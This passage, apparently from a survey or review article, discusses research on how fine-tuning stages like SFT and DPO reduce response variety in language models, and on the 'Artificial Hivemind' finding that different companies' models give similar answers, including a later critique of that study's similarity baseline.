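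The measure can fall even when responses do not become more alike. If ten responses have nothing in common, reading nine of them does not help predict the tenth, so $a$ equals $h$ and the score is $h \times 2^{-h}$. That is 0.50 at 1 bit per byte but 0.35 at half a bit. If SFT taught the model a plainer and more predictable style, that may explain part of the fall. Style is unlikely to explain all of it, because embedding distance and distinct word sequences showed the same loss of variety on the same outputs.

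The two studies also sampled differently. Khoriaty and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and cut responses off at 100 tokens, while Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 and scored whole answers. Temperature probably matters less than one might expect. Karouzos and colleagues found that embedding distance was on average only 11% lower with their settings than with those recommended for the Olmo 3 base model, which include a temperature of 1.0, though they ran this check only on the base model. The length limit may matter more, because the first 100 tokens of a chat answer often contain its stock phrases.

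Two studies of the released OLMo 2 stages also disagree about which stage reduces variety most. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest losses at DPO, while Khoriaty and colleagues found them at SFT. Training data cannot easily explain the difference, because both studied the released models. The prompts are a likely reason. Peeperkorn and colleagues supplied human openings that kept the base model on task, whereas Khoriaty and colleagues gave it a bare request, and it may reply to that with almost anything. SFT then removes a good deal of variety just by teaching the model to answer. The two studies also measured variety in different ways.

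Measurements of these checkpoints, however accurate, would not show whether SFT or DPO narrows a model more, because in every pipeline described here that uses both, DPO comes after SFT and trains on different data. In Olmo 3's Think line, DPO also used less than a tenth as many examples as SFT. Separating their effects would require running each method from the same starting model on the same outputs, ideally in both orders. Ettinger and colleagues used much of this design when they trained one Olmo 3 SFT model further with either SFT or DPO, but they compared benchmark scores rather than variety.

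### Similar answers from different makers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that users who find one model repetitive may gain less variety than they hope by switching to another company's. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chats, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models. They analysed 25 of the models in detail.

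For 79% of requests, the average similarity (one minus embedding distance) between responses from the same model was above 0.8. The average between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.81. Both of these models wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues also selected the 50 most similar responses to each request from the pool of 1,250. On average, these came from about eight different models.

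To show that such similarities are high, Jiang and colleagues compared them with those between responses to unrelated requests, which were only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to this baseline because two answers to the same request share a topic, and usually a length and tone, even if their ideas differ. Using responses from the original study, they measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some real convergence therefore remains, but much less than the original baseline suggests.

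The best-known example also needs correcting. Jiang and colleagues describe the models' metaphors for time as forming two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label responses from 43 of the original models, 90% of the responses used the river and only 3% used weaving. The rest used many rare comparisons. The models therefore favoured one metaphor even more than the two-cluster description implies, although time was among the least varied of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

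Neither study shows whether people's answers would be more varied, since the river is a very old human metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They found that the repetition persists. Across 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805.

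Some of the similarity between responses seems to come with model size. In the Qwen1.5 family, the share of requests whose responses had an average similarity above 0.8 rose from 23% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 85% for the 72-billion-parameter model. Smaller models' responses may vary more partly because they go off topic.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses, and found that reward models' scores tracked these ratings less well among responses that people considered about equally good. This weakness could contribute to narrowing, because training can magnify such errors. With β at 0.05, wrongly scoring one of two equally good answers 0.2 higher would multiply its odds relative to the other's by about 55 in the ideal model. Reward models that share such errors could push different companies' models towards the same answers, though nobody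 has shown that this happened.

The survey cannot show why the models are similar. It tested only post-trained models, so it has no earlier stage to compare them with, and the makers of the closed models do not disclose their data. Two companies' models could sound alike because they learned from the same web pages, because one trained on text generated by the other, or because their raters had similar tastes. Jiang and colleagues leave separating the contributions of pretraining, SFT and RLHF to future work. Running the same 100 requests on base models would show how much of the similarity existed before fine-tuning, but for most closed models only the makers could do this.
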